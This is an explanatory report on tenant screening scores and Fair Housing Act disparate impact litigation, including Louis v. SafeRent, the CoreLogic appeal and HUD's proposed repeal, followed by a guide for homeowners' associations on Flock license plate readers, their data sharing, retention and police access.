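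A screening company that tests its score against what tenants later did faces two problems. It can observe only the tenants landlords accepted, so it doesn't learn how many rejected applicants would have paid. The result also depends on how the company defines a bad tenant. If it uses eviction filings, the score will partly predict which landlords file quickly, since one landlord may file when rent is a week late while another waits much longer.

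A score can also be useful on average and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hypothetical tenants will fall two months behind on rent, and a score flags 200 tenants, including 50 of those 100. The flagged tenants are four times as likely to fall behind as the rest (25 percent against about 6 percent), but 150 of the 200 would not fall two months behind.

Whether such a score is worth using depends partly on who bears the consequences of its mistakes. A landlord with several applicants waiting loses almost nothing by rejecting someone who would have paid the rent, but the rejected applicant has to keep searching and may have to pay another fee. A landlord with empty apartments has more reason to care, because each unnecessary rejection can mean another month without rent.

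Before relying on a score, a landlord should ask the vendor what the score predicts and how many tenants in each score range later fell behind on rent. The results should come from properties with similar rents and include separate figures for voucher holders. If the vendor has only examples of satisfied customers, the landlord has no basis for choosing a cutoff.

### Settings for a careful landlord

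A careful landlord would write down the standards before the first application arrives and choose settings that send doubtful cases to a person:

- **Matching.** Require a full name and date of birth for criminal records, and a full name and past address for evictions. If the court record lacks one of these, somebody should check before it counts.
- **Criminal charges.** Set the lookback period to zero for charges that did not lead to a conviction. If the landlord wants to consider a pending charge for serious violence, a manager should read the file.
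- **Convictions.** Count only offenses that bear on the safety of residents or the property, with a lookback of a few years for most of them. A 99-year period treats a 20-year-old's offense as relevant for life.
- **Evictions.** Count only recent judgments against the tenant. Leave out dismissed, settled and sealed cases, and combine entries with the same case number.
- **Income.** For voucher holders, compare income with the tenant's share of the rent. If the rent is $1,500 and the voucher covers $1,200, an income of three times the tenant's share is $900 a month, not $4,500.
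- **Scores.** Do not reject anyone on a score alone. Ask for the records behind it.

The report should say "further review" instead of "decline", the wording some of CoreLogic's customers chose. Whoever makes the decision needs to see the full record. If the landlord worries that commissions will influence leasing staff, as Winn did, a manager who earns no commission can read the flagged files within a day or two. The applicant should have a chance to explain a record before the decision, while the apartment is still available.

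Denial letters should not go out automatically. CrimSAFE could email them after a delay unless the landlord cancelled them, so an applicant would get a denial if a busy manager did nothing. Requiring a manager to approve each letter is safer.

The landlord should also check the vendor's work once a year, which can be done by comparing 50 randomly chosen flagged reports with the court files. If 17 percent of flags concerned the wrong person, the sample would contain eight or nine such errors on average. If the sample contained none, the true rate would probably be below 6 percent, though not necessarily zero. A landlord with fewer than 50 flags a year can check them all.

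## Testing screening for discrimination and assigning liability

Even when a screening company matches every record to the right person, a landlord's rule can reject far more Black or Hispanic applicants than white ones. Such a rule may be unlawful under the Fair Housing Act (FHA) even if nobody intended to discriminate, because the act covers disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that appears neutral. An applicant has to prove the harm and sue the party that caused it, which is hard when the landlord and the screening company each say the other was responsible.

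### The three steps

HUD wrote the current test into its regulations in 2013. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, applies it in this order:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, such as getting the rent paid.
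3. If the defendant succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

Courts disagree about how much the first step requires. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the FHA allows disparate impact claims, but it described a "robust causality requirement". The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reads this as a more demanding test than HUD's. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires proof that the challenged policy, and not some other factor, caused the gap. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, does not treat the phrase as a new rule for juries, though it still requires a direct link between the practice and the harm. The same statistics might therefore satisfy the first step in New York but not in Texas.

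### A worked example

Suppose a landlord rejects everyone below a minimum credit score, and an applicant proposes using past rent payments instead. The figures are illustrative. The ratio is the second group's pass rate divided by the first group's.

| Rule | First group, 400 applicants | Second group, 200 applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum credit score | 300 pass (75%) | 90 pass (45%) | 0.60 |
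| Record of past rent payments | 280 pass (70%) | 126 pass (63%) | 0.90 |

With this many applicants, chance does not plausibly explain a 30-point gap. A small landlord's figures would be less convincing. If 15 of 20 applicants passed in one group and 9 of 20 in the other, the pass rates would be the same as in the first row, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

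People often compare the ratio with 0.80, a benchmark known as the four-fifths rule. It comes from federal hiring guidelines, which treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. HUD's housing rule contains no such number, so neither a ratio of 0.60 nor one of 0.90 determines whether there was a violation.

The four-fifths rule may not last in employment law either. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* reported that the Justice Department has accused the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) of using its guidelines to pressure employers to consider race. In October 2026, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the rule.

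The four-fifths rule also works badly for criminal record filters, because they reject few people. If a filter rejects 1.5 percent of one group and 6 percent of another, the pass rates are 98.5 and 94 percent. Their ratio is 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold, even though members of the second group are four times as likely to be rejected.

In the credit score example, the applicant would still have to show that the minimum score caused the gap. If the landlord also requires an income of three times the rent, the income rule may have rejected many of the same people. If the applicant succeeds, the landlord would have to show that the minimum score is necessary, which would require some evidence that it predicts missed rent.

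At the third step, the two sides would argue about whether the alternative works as well. If 6 percent of accepted tenants fell two months behind on rent under either rule, that would be about 23 of the 390 tenants accepted under the credit score rule and 24 of the 406 accepted under the alternative, and the landlord would have little reason to object. If the alternative doubled the rate to 12 percent, about 49 tenants would fall behind, and the landlord could reasonably say that it does not serve the same interest. Neither side can get these figures from the landlord's files, because the alternative accepts people the landlord turned away. They would need results from another landlord who already uses it.

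### Testing a rule before anyone sues

A landlord can run much of this test in advance by keeping a year of applications, including the rejected ones, and asking the screening company to rerun them with one criterion switched off at a time. If leaving out dismissed eviction cases cuts a 30-point gap to 20 points, the landlord knows which setting to reconsider. The landlord can't simply add up the effects of separate criteria, because some applicants fail more than one.

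Landlords often don't know applicants' race, which makes it harder to test screening for racial discrimination. They can ask for it on a voluntary form that leasing staff never see, or have a statistician estimate it from surnames and neighborhoods. The estimates are often wrong about individuals but can be good enough to compare large groups. Testing for discrimination against voucher holders is easier because the landlord already knows which applicants have vouchers.

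If the test reveals a problem, the landlord should change the rule for everyone. Adjusting individual applicants' results by race would be intentional discrimination.

The screening contract is unlikely to protect a landlord who skips this testing. WinnResidential's agreement with its screening company made Winn "solely and exclusively responsible" for complying with the law in its use of reports, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut. The company's other customers typically agreed to the same term. Before signing, a landlord can ask for the vendor's own test results, particularly for a score, since only the vendor can remove inputs from it.

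### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that paid about 69 percent of her rent. Metropolitan Management Group rejected her application for an apartment at Granada Highlands, a complex it ran, because her SafeRent Score was too low. Louis offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime.

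Louis sued Metropolitan and the screening company SafeRent Solutions in May 2022. Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, and a Somerville nonprofit that helps people find housing joined her in suing SafeRent. Judge Angel Kelley's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) summarizes the plaintiffs' allegations about how the product worked. SafeRent combined credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, evictions and other data into a score from 200 to 800. Landlords chose the minimum score they would accept but could not change the formula or see how much weight each factor had.

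One of the plaintiffs' two arguments concerned credit data. In October 2021 the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers, so a screening score that relies heavily on credit should tend to rank Black and Hispanic applicants lower. The plaintiffs said that much of this data, such as debts unrelated to housing, does little to predict whether someone will pay the rent.

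The other part concerned vouchers, which the score did not account for. On a $1,500 apartment, a voucher like Louis's would pay $1,035 directly to the landlord, and only the remaining $465 would depend on her. On average, vouchers cover more than 73 percent of the rent, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case page from the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein. A score that treats the full rent as at risk exaggerates what the landlord could lose, though a landlord still has reasons to care whether a voucher holder pays the remaining share and looks after the apartment.

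SafeRent argued that the FHA did not apply to it because it was not a landlord and made no housing decisions. In January 2023, the federal government disagreed in a statement of interest, a brief it can file in a case to which it is not a party. According to the Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* (2023), the government argued that the act covers companies that screen residents and explained what a disparate impact complaint has to allege.

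On July 26, 2023, Kelley allowed the FHA claims against both companies to continue. The act prohibits making housing "unavailable" because of race, and Kelley reasoned that this language concerns the result of an action and is not limited to landlords. If SafeRent alone controlled how it calculated the scores, and landlords followed them, then SafeRent could effectively be deciding who got an apartment. Kelley dismissed the claims brought against SafeRent under a state consumer protection law.

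A judge has to accept a plaintiff's factual allegations at this stage, so the ruling did not find that the score discriminated. According to the complaint, a different landlord rejected Douglas after a SafeRent screening but accepted her on appeal, so at least one SafeRent customer was able to overrule the result.

The case ended without a trial. On November 20, 2024, Kelley approved a $2.275 million settlement that also limits how SafeRent scores voucher holders for five years. SafeRent did not admit wrongdoing. No court has decided, on evidence, whether a proprietary tenant score has an unlawful disparate impact.

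### The Arroyo family's fourteen months

The CoreLogic case, which did reach trial, involved the same company, since SafeRent Solutions was formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The company sold CrimSAFE, the criminal record filter that WinnResidential used to screen Mikhail Arroyo.

Winn denied Mikhail's application on April 26, 2016, over a pending shoplifting charge, but his mother, Carmen, did not learn the reason until December. Winn's letter about the denial never reached the family, and the building's manager gave Carmen CoreLogic's phone number.

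Arroyo spent most of the rest of the year trying to get her son Mikhail's file. A court had appointed her as his conservator, to act for him, and in June she sent CoreLogic an incomplete form with a copy of her conservator's certificate. The certificate stated that it was invalid without the court's impressed seal, and the copy showed no seal. CoreLogic wrote to her, but the letter came back undelivered.

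In September CoreLogic told her it needed a power of attorney signed by Mikhail, whose injury had left him without the legal capacity to give one. After she passed on a lawyer's objection in November, CoreLogic agreed to accept the certificate if the seal was visible. She sent another copy the next day, again without a visible seal, and did not respond when CoreLogic called three times about it.

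By December the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a local advocacy group, was helping Arroyo, and she filed a complaint against Winn with the state's human rights commission. The commission held a hearing on June 13, 2017, and Winn let Mikhail move in ten days later.

Arroyo settled with Winn. In April 2018 she and the center sued CoreLogic, alleging, among other things, that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Hispanic and African American applicants. In 2023 the trial court ruled for CoreLogic on the FHA and against it on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), and both sides appealed.

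### What the Second Circuit decided

On February 20, 2026, nearly eight years after the suit began, the Second Circuit ruled for CoreLogic on all three main issues.

First, the center had no standing, meaning no injury of its own that would entitle it to sue. It had spent money investigating CoreLogic, assisting applicants and changing its training, but the Supreme Court had held in a 2024 case about an abortion drug that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. The center had asked to drop its appeal five months after oral argument, but the judges refused and ruled against it. The ruling also ended its claim on behalf of African American applicants, because the Arroyos are Hispanic and could not pursue it.

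Fair housing groups may still be able to sue if a screening product interferes directly with a service they provide. In *Louis*, Kelley accepted the Somerville nonprofit's standing because SafeRent's scores made it harder to place clients in apartments. That ruling came before the Supreme Court's 2024 decision, but the nonprofit more closely resembled a counseling service whose standing the Court had upheld in 1982. A group that mainly advocates and educates now needs to find an affected applicant.

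Second, CoreLogic did not cause the denial. The trial judge had treated whether the FHA applied to CoreLogic as a threshold question. The appeals judges rejected that approach and held that the act does not exclude any class of defendant. But they also held that liability usually extends only to the first step after the defendant's conduct. CoreLogic supplied a tool, and Winn then chose which records counted, hid the details from its leasing staff and rejected the application.

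Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented discriminatory policies by excluding old records and charges without convictions from its product. The judges answered that federal law allows companies to report many of those records. They also rejected a comparison of Winn to a "cat's paw", the legal term for a decision maker whom a biased person uses as a tool, because they reasoned that Winn was applying its own policies, not CoreLogic's.

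Third, CoreLogic was not liable under the FCRA for withholding the file. The trial judge had awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages for the months when the company demanded a power of attorney that Mikhail could not give. The appeals judges reversed this because Arroyo did not send a valid certificate even after learning what was wrong with the one she had sent, so she could not show that the earlier demand had kept her from the file. They also rejected her disability discrimination claims. CoreLogic had never received another request from a conservator, so there was no evidence that its procedures affected anyone else.

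The holding on causation fits poorly with Winn's statement in the state proceeding that it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic had encouraged that trust by saying in a 2015 sales document that CrimSAFE would relieve staff of "the burden of interpreting criminal search results" and deliver an "accept/decline leasing decision". Yet the judges agreed with the trial court that no landlord using CrimSAFE could reasonably believe that CoreLogic made the landlord's decisions.

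Both can be true, because Winn could trust the report and still have the power to approve Mikhail. The judges' reasoning therefore puts responsibility on the landlord, so an applicant should normally start with a claim against the landlord. But Arroyo had settled with Winn, and no court decided whether Winn's screening policy had an unlawful disparate impact.

### Comparing the two cases

The two products gave landlords different amounts of control. In the table, the SafeRent column lists the plaintiffs' allegations, and the CrimSAFE column lists facts established at trial.

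| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided what counted against applicants | The landlord, by type, severity and age of record | The company, with undisclosed weights |
| What the landlord chose | The lookback periods, who saw the records and the final decision | The minimum score |
| What the landlord could see | The full record, unless it turned off access | The score, but not how the company calculated it |
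| Stage of the case | Appeal after a ten-day trial | Motion to dismiss |
| Result | Company not liable | Claims allowed to continue, then settled |

Kelley distinguished the CoreLogic trial decision, issued six days before the ruling in *Louis*, because it concerned a different product and followed a trial. The Second Circuit's later decision does not bind federal courts in Massachusetts, but a company in SafeRent's position would now argue that a landlord's choice of a minimum score, followed by a rejection letter, breaks the chain of causation as Winn's choices did.

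An applicant could reasonably respond that Winn, as the Second Circuit emphasized, used its own criteria and was not a "mere conduit" for CoreLogic's. A landlord who automatically follows a formula that nobody outside the company can inspect looks much more like a conduit, especially after telling the applicant that it cannot override the result.

The reasoning gives screening companies an incentive to offer many settings and state in the contract that the customer decides, even if they expect customers to keep the defaults. An applicant is usually safer bringing a claim against the landlord and adding the screening company if it controlled the criteria. Evidence of that control could include the denial letter, any refusal to consider an appeal and the company's advertising.

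### The federal retreat

The federal government supported the plaintiffs' view of the law in *Louis* but has since reversed its policy. In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". On September 16 HUD's fair housing office issued a memo on its enforcement priorities, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The consumer lawyers at NCLC (2026) told the agency in a comment that HUD would prioritize intentional discrimination and had withdrawn documents that explained or mentioned disparate impact, including a 2016 guide to proving such cases.

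On January 14, 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to repeal its disparate impact rule entirely. HUD had adopted the rule's three-step test in 2013 and narrowed it in 2020, but a federal judge blocked the 2020 version before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 test in 2023. HUD now argues that courts should interpret the FHA themselves, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they owe no deference to an agency's reading of a statute. HUD also says that repeal would not change anyone's rights or obligations.

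State attorneys general objected that HUD had given no reasoned explanation and had cut the usual 60-day comment period to 30 days, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). They warned that losing the rule would confuse housing providers and create more work for state agencies.

In August HUD (2026) extended the proposal to its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers recipients of federal money, such as public housing agencies. The new comment period ran until October 9. HUD had apparently not issued a final rule by early December, so the three-step regulation remained in place, though HUD is unlikely to vigorously enforce a rule it no longer supports. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases in August. The FTC can still pursue inaccurate reports under the FCRA, because those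 cases do not depend on disparate impact.

Repealing the regulation would not repeal the statute, as HUD says, but it would still matter to applicants who can't afford a lawyer. HUD investigates complaints for free, while a private disparate impact case requires statistics and usually an expert witness. Courts would also lose a shared text to cite. The Second Circuit quoted the regulation in its CoreLogic decision five weeks after HUD proposed to repeal it.

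### What courts and states keep alive

*Inclusive Communities* remains the law until the Supreme Court overrules it or Congress amends the FHA, so applicants can still bring disparate impact claims in federal court. One exception in the act lets landlords reject people because of a conviction for making or distributing illegal drugs. The Second Circuit pointed out that Congress would not have needed this exception if the act did not otherwise cover denials based on criminal history.

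States can go further than the FHA. The act does not protect voucher holders as such, so the FHA claims in *Louis* were about race. Massachusetts law prohibits discrimination against people who receive housing assistance and also prohibits aiding or abetting a violation. Kelley relied on the aiding provision to let the state discrimination claims against SafeRent continue. That provision gives applicants another way to sue a screening company, even if a court finds that the landlord made the final decision.

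In September 2026 the Massachusetts Attorney General published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* with 13 other attorneys general, from Maryland, New York, California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. They describe disparate impact liability as lawful and enforceable, and say that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite statutes passed by Congress. The guidance creates no new rights, but it warns landlords in those states that federal withdrawal will not necessarily protect them.

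New Jersey is not among the fourteen. Like Illinois, it has moved to preserve or strengthen disparate impact liability, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade group. A similar effort in Delaware stalled. The paper concerns lending, so landlords in these states would need to check the housing law separately.

States also face pressure through their federal funding. In March 2026, attorneys general sued over HUD guidance that they say bars state and local fair housing agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims. Orrick (2026) reports that the attorneys general also accuse HUD of threatening to decertify agencies that enforce state protections for groups the FHA does not list, including people with criminal records and people who pay with housing assistance.

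### Arguments for and against disparate impact liability

The executive order's main objection is that unequal outcomes create a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination". The CoreLogic case is strong evidence against that description, since the plaintiffs lost at the first step after years of litigation. But pressure to settle is a fair concern, even if the formal test is hard for plaintiffs to meet. Few defendants want to spend eight years in court, and SafeRent paid more than $2 million without anyone proving that its score was unlawful.

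HUD makes a more serious argument in its August notice, which is that an organization that fears liability has to study its results by race and may then treat people differently to equalize them, which equal protection law generally forbids. HUD adds that the usual racial categories are arbitrary and that checking for disparities costs money. The argument concerns Title VI, which the Supreme Court has read as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. The Court reached a different conclusion about the FHA in *Inclusive Communities*. Even so, a small landlord could reasonably worry about being liable for a disparity that only statistical analysis would reveal.

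The danger of racial balancing depends on the remedy. A landlord who stops counting dismissed eviction cases treats every applicant alike, unlike one who lowers the required score for one race. The law can require the first kind of change without allowing the second, though critics may still object to choosing a rule partly because of its racial effects.

Supporters say that the doctrine catches discrimination that people hide or do not recognize in themselves. The California Civil Rights Department (2026) lists occupancy limits, English-only policies and the use of criminal history among the practices the doctrine can cover. Intent is even harder to prove with screening software, because a formula has no motives, the company may keep its weights secret, and the landlord may know only the score. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, a landlord could use a formula that rejected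 one group far more often and did not help predict missed rent, as long as nobody had chosen it because it rejected that group.

The third step also limits what a landlord can lose, because an applicant wins there only by showing that another rule would serve the landlord's interests. Cases are harder when nobody knows whether the alternative works. Little public evidence shows that tenant scores predict missed rent, so a landlord who had to prove at the second step that a score was necessary might well fail. Landlords and screening companies therefore have a strong reason to contest causation at the first step, as CoreLogic did.

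## Running license plate readers in a community

A license plate reader at the gate records everyone who drives in, while screening software evaluates only people who apply to live there. The people recorded include guests, cleaners and delivery drivers, who have no vote in the association and may not notice the camera. Flock Safety started in 2017 with homeowners' associations as its first customers and later began selling to police departments, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*.

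Nobody outside Flock Safety knows how many associations use its license plate readers. The Intercept called its 2023 count of more than 200 the most comprehensive to date, and nobody seems to have repeated it. Flock's *Flock for Neighborhoods* advertises more than 12,000 communities, twice the figure on some of the company's other pages, without saying how many are associations. Residents without an association can also form a company and buy cameras. Even if all 12,000 communities were associations, they would be about 3 percent of the associations in the country. Flock's whole network, including police cameras, has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states, according to company figures in the Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over 'surveillance' network*.

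### What a reader records

The camera usually sits on a solar-powered pole. Each record contains the plate number, the vehicle's make, model and color, and the date, time and camera location. Flock Safety says in *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026) that it does not collect names, addresses or the driver's identity through its readers. But many associations keep a list of residents' cars for parking permits or gate passes, so a manager can often match a plate to a name in seconds.

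Ramsey points out that the picture may also show who is in the car, depending on the camera's angle. Aiming the camera at the rear of the car mostly avoids this.

Jon Polly, a security consultant, told Security Management that Flock's cameras depend heavily on light and weather and struggle with fast traffic. Cars slow down at a neighborhood entrance, so it is one of the easier places to read a plate. If the software misreads a plate, it files the car under the wrong number, so a search for the right number will miss it.

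### Searches and hot lists

When someone steals a bicycle from a garage between 2 and 4 a.m., the manager can look at every car the readers recorded in those two hours, or only the white pickups if a neighbor noticed one. If the manager already has a plate number, the system can instead show each time that car passed a reader. Searching by plate reveals much more about one person because it shows when they come and go.

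A hot list is a list of wanted plates that triggers an alert when a camera reads one of them. Flock checks every new plate against state police lists and the FBI's national crime database.

It is unclear whether an association can make its own hot list. In the ACLU guide *How to Fight Deployment of Flock Mass Surveillance Cameras in Your Community*, Marlow and Stanley (2026) write that private camera owners can. Flock told The Intercept that private owners can't and have to refer plates to the police. Before signing, a board should ask the vendor to demonstrate whether the system allows private lists, because one would let a director get an alert whenever a particular neighbor came home.

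Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, reports fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts. Langley (2026) writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the system compares both the plate and the issuing state with the list, drops doubtful readings and relies on an officer to check the plate by eye. The error figure excludes unreported mistakes, and an officer who sees that the plate is wrong and drives on may not report it. False alerts can be dangerous. In 2020 police handcuffed a Black mother and several children after a reader wrongly matched their SUV to a stolen motorcycle from another state.

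### Who may search, and which police can see the data

The first setting to choose is who may search. An association's administrator can see only the association's own cameras, according to the Town of Zionsville, Indiana. One manager and one backup are probably enough, each with a separate login. Directors don't need logins, since they can ask the manager to run a search and give a reason, which leaves a record.

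Next, the board decides whether to share its records with the local police. Sharing is off by default, according to Flock Safety's *Customers Own and Control Their Flock Data* (2026). If the board turns it on, officers can search the association's records and receive alerts when a listed car drives in. Otherwise, the manager can still send the police specific records after a crime, but nobody gets an alert when a stolen car arrives at the gate.

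The Intercept reported that 14 associations in Rancho Palos Verdes, California, received city grants for cameras in 2021 and in return had to let the sheriff's department search and download the data.

The sharing agreement may cover more agencies than the board expects. For example, an agreement on the Tulsa Police Department's website shares an owner's cameras with "law enforcement entities contracting with Flock", which is not limited to agencies in Tulsa.

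Even police departments have lost track of their data-sharing settings. In early 2026 the police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had turned on a nationwide setting without telling them, which let federal agencies search the city's data. A statewide setting on 29 of the 30 cameras had also let more than 250 California agencies run about 600,000 unauthorized searches, according to the City of Berkeley (2026). The police chief shut off every camera, and the city council canceled the contract. Syracuse, New York, shared its data nationwide by mistake, and other agencies searched it 4.4 million times in a year.

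Flock Safety acknowledged in an email to police in California that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some California communities. Flock Safety (2026) also wrote that it disabled national searches for all California agencies in March 2025 and later blocked new sharing with out-of-state agencies.

These were police systems with paid staff, and a volunteer board is less likely to notice a wrong setting. The board can ask the manager to open the sharing page at a meeting every few months, and record in the minutes which agencies have access.

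### How long to keep the records

Suppose an association's readers log 2,000 passing cars a day and it keeps the records for 30 days. It holds 60,000 records at any time, perhaps to investigate two incidents a month. If each investigation covers a two-hour period, the association needs about 330 records for both, a little over half of 1 percent of the total. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that the readers record cars in both directions.

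| Records kept for | Total records held | Records of a resident who drives out and back once a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60,000 | 60 |
| 21 days | 42,000 | 42 |
| 7 days | 14,000 | 14 |
| 2 days | 4,000 | 4 |

An estimate of two incidents a month may be too high. The association's license plate readers in Lakeway, Texas, contributed to two theft investigations in six months, according to Community Impact's *Rough Hollow surveillance cameras to be removed from Lakeway city streets* (2021).

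Deleting records sooner loses some evidence, though probably not much. Langley reports that over 90 percent of searches without a full plate happen within a week. If that held for an association with 24 incidents a year, keeping records for seven days instead of 30 would leave two or three incidents without plate records. The loss could be greater in a community where people travel a lot, because someone who comes home from a two-week vacation to a burgled house will report it too late. Even 30 days is too short for an owner who is away for four months.

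In August 2026 Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, but only for new police customers. Associations keep their existing period unless they ask for a change, so a board that has read about the seven-day default may still be storing records for 30 days. The board can find its period on the order form in its Flock contract.

A manager can download the relevant records as soon as someone reports a crime. Automatic deletion does not remove downloaded copies, so the association needs its own deadline for deleting them.

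### Audit logs and the resident opt-out

Flock's system logs searches, but the log deters misuse only if someone reads it. Once a month, a director who cannot search the system could compare the log with the incident reports, looking for searches without a matching incident and repeated searches for one plate. With two incidents a month there should be only a handful of searches, so the check would take a few minutes. The board should also ask whether its log includes police searches of its cameras.

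Residents could then get a short report listing the number of searches, the reasons, the agencies and the results. The Westfield association in Texas instead passed on Flock's own newsletter, as described in My Neighborhood News' *Westfield HOA Highlights Transparency and Community Safety in New Technology Update* (2026). The newsletter's examples came from Atlanta, Virginia and Berkeley, and residents learned nothing from them about how anyone had used the cameras at their own gate.

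The last setting is Flock's Safe List, on which residents can register their cars. The board chooses whether registration only marks a car as a resident's or keeps its records out of the association's system. Flock Safety's *Privacy and Ethics Factsheet* presents the list partly as a way to tell residents from outsiders after a crime. Anyone who wants to opt out should therefore ask which option the board has chosen and whether the police can still receive an alert about a registered car.

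To use the Safe List, residents have to tell the association which plates are theirs, but regular visitors such as cleaners cannot opt out at all. GAAR notes that the list doesn't affect Flock cameras elsewhere. Langley told Ramsey that either boards usually don't offer the option or few owners use it. The main objection to the list is that a resident who commits a crime could escape notice.

### What the vendor controls under the contract

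Flock's customers own their data and decide who may see it, but Flock runs the database and writes the standard contract. *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026), by Flock's chief legal officer, describes changes the company made to its terms in August. Haley writes that Flock "does not and will not sell Customer Data". Sharing data without the customer's permission now counts as a breach, and Flock can no longer decide on its own to give customers' confidential data to a government agency in an emergency.

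Other changes favor Flock. It can suspend a customer when it reasonably suspects misuse. A broken camera does not count as a service disruption. The association is responsible for any notices, signs or consents that the law requires.

The most disputed term is a license in the February 2026 version of Flock's terms and conditions. Van Pelt, a critic, writes in *The Deal has been Altered Further* (2026) that it gave Flock an "irrevocable, perpetual, worldwide license" to use customer data to support and improve its products. Flock could therefore keep using an association's data this way after the association cancels. In *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026), Flock Safety defends the license as standard in the software industry and says it does not permit the sale of data.

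Haley's August summary mentions clearer duties to delete data when a contract ends but no change to the license. A board should ask how those duties and the license interact, and could propose limiting the license to data that cannot identify a car.

The February terms also sent disputes to arbitration under Georgia law and capped Flock's liability at 12 months of fees, even for gross negligence, by van Pelt's reading. Under that cap, an association that pays $10,000 a year could recover no more than $10,000 from Flock after a serious data breach. Negotiating before signing is worthwhile because the standard terms do not override a separately negotiated agreement.

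### Brentwood and Indigo Lake Estates

The Shadow Lakes association in Brentwood, California, put four Flock license plate readers at the entrances and exits of its development, which led to a dispute in August 2026. Several residents told ABC7 that they learned about the cameras only when they saw them, and many said they might have supported the idea if the board had told them first.

The board replied that it had told homeowners through a January survey, several open meetings between November 2025 and June 2026, and newsletters before and after installation, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Neighbors raise privacy concerns after Brentwood HOA installs Flock cameras* (2026). It conceded that some homeowners may not have opened the messages. Both accounts could be accurate. The survey identified security as a major concern, but people who worry about security have not necessarily agreed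 to license plate readers. A letter to every home with the proposal and the date of the vote would have been harder to miss.

The association said it keeps the data for 30 days and only management can administer the system. To justify the cameras, it pointed to continuing thefts despite about $300,000 a year in security patrols. Its example was a car stolen about two weeks after the cameras were fully installed, which does little to show that they deter theft.

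A Brentwood council member called the system mass surveillance, and the council planned to discuss rules for private readers. GAAR reports that the city has since sought to revoke the permit for an association's Flock system after complaints about private surveillance on public streets. This appears to be the same system. ArcaMax reports that the city's own police have 62 Flock devices.

Indigo Lake Estates, a gated community in Montgomery County, Texas, got cameras at its three entrances in late August. In ABC13 Houston's *'It's an invasion of privacy'* (2026), residents say they had little chance to object. The article reports no reply from the board beyond a written policy, which is stricter than Brentwood's. The policy limits the cameras to public safety and prohibits using them to monitor residents or enforce association rules. The association keeps records for seven days unless the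 police preserve them for an active investigation, and residents can opt out by registering their cars.

Joy Herbert, a resident, noticed that one page of the policy listed six agencies with access to the cameras, while another listed three, leaving it unclear who can see the data. Richard Weaver, a lawyer interviewed by the station, said that a Texas association generally doesn't have to notify residents unless its deed restrictions require it. Owners can vote out the board or amend the restrictions, which takes 67 percent of the vote unless the restrictions set a lower threshold.

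Opponents have more leverage when a camera stands on public land, because the association may need the city's permission. The city of Lakeway had an association's readers removed from its streets. A staff report in California Coastal Commission (2021) files describes another city requiring an encroachment permit for association cameras, with a finding that they would not harm public health or safety. A board should confirm who owns the land before ordering a camera pole.

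### Why the police may not need a warrant

Courts do not usually consider a private party's voluntary handover of something it already has to the police a search under the Fourth Amendment. Police can therefore accept a month of gate records from an association without a warrant. Drivers also have little expectation of privacy in a plate that anyone on the road can see.

An association might count as an agent of the police if officers directed the surveillance. In emails obtained by The Intercept, a Lakeway police sergeant told Flock that he was "planting a bug in the ear of the HOA". That shows encouragement, but if an association chose and paid for the cameras itself, a claim that it acted for the police would still be hard to win.

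The amount of data could matter too. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the police generally need a warrant to get a week of a phone's location records. License plate readers at one gate reveal far less than that, but a search across thousands of linked cameras comes closer.

Private collection can also get around state limits on the police. The Intercept describes an association near Seattle that gave local police access to its readers, although Washington restricted plate tracking. A board that wants the police to get a warrant can leave data sharing with them turned off and require a warrant in its policy. A court can still order the board to produce the records.

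### Immigration searches

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that the immigration agency ICE was getting data from Flock's network by asking local police to search it, according to Security Management. State audits and reporting also found that immigration searches had reached cameras in states that prohibit such searches. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) acknowledged that Flock had also worked directly with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations in limited pilot programs, and said that some of the company's earlier public statements had been inaccurate.

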